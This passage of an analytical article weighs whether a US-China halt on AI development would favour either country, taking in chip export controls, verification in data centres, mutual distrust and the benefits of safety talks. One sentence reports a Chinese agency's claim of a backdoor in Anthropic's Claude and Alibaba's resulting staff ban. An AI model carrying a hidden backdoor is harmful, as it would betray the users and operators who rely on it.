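American skeptics fear that a halt would help China catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. A country that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to stop unless a halt gives it time to solve its main problem, which for China is chips. During a halt, Huawei could improve its processors while Chinese researchers studied American methods, and China might restart with a smaller disadvantage. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that, he said, attackers were already using.

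Chinese skeptics fear that talk of restraint is a way to preserve the American lead. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks in May lend support to this suspicion. He said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" because the United States was ahead, and doubted that they would be talking if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

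On November 16, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department also further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The measure could make a halt easier to verify, since training abroad is a gap in Beijing's own monitoring. But Chinese officials have reason to see it as part of a campaign to hold their companies back. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

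Beijing has long argued against accepting limits while it is behind. Global Times wrote that nuclear talks among China, Russia and the United States would be neither fair nor realistic because China's arsenal is so much smaller. Chinese officials could make the same argument about AI, since a halt that began tomorrow would leave their companies behind American ones.

Both fears are reasonable, but they could not both come true under the same agreement. If chip production and sales continued freely during a halt, China would probably gain, because it is shorter of computing power. If American export controls stayed in place and the agreement also capped Chinese chip production, the American lead would probably last. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the terms on chips, which neither government has shown any willingness to negotiate as part of an AI safety agreement.

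Distrust of each other's technology would also make China and the United States slow to allow the monitoring devices that verification would require into their data centers. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a cycle in which each country treats the other's technology as a threat. The United States has restricted Chinese robots and power inverters over cybersecurity concerns. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

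Washington and Beijing can benefit from AI safety talks without trusting each other. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn the same about the United States. Chow's article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Chinese officials can read, so they may say less in the talks.
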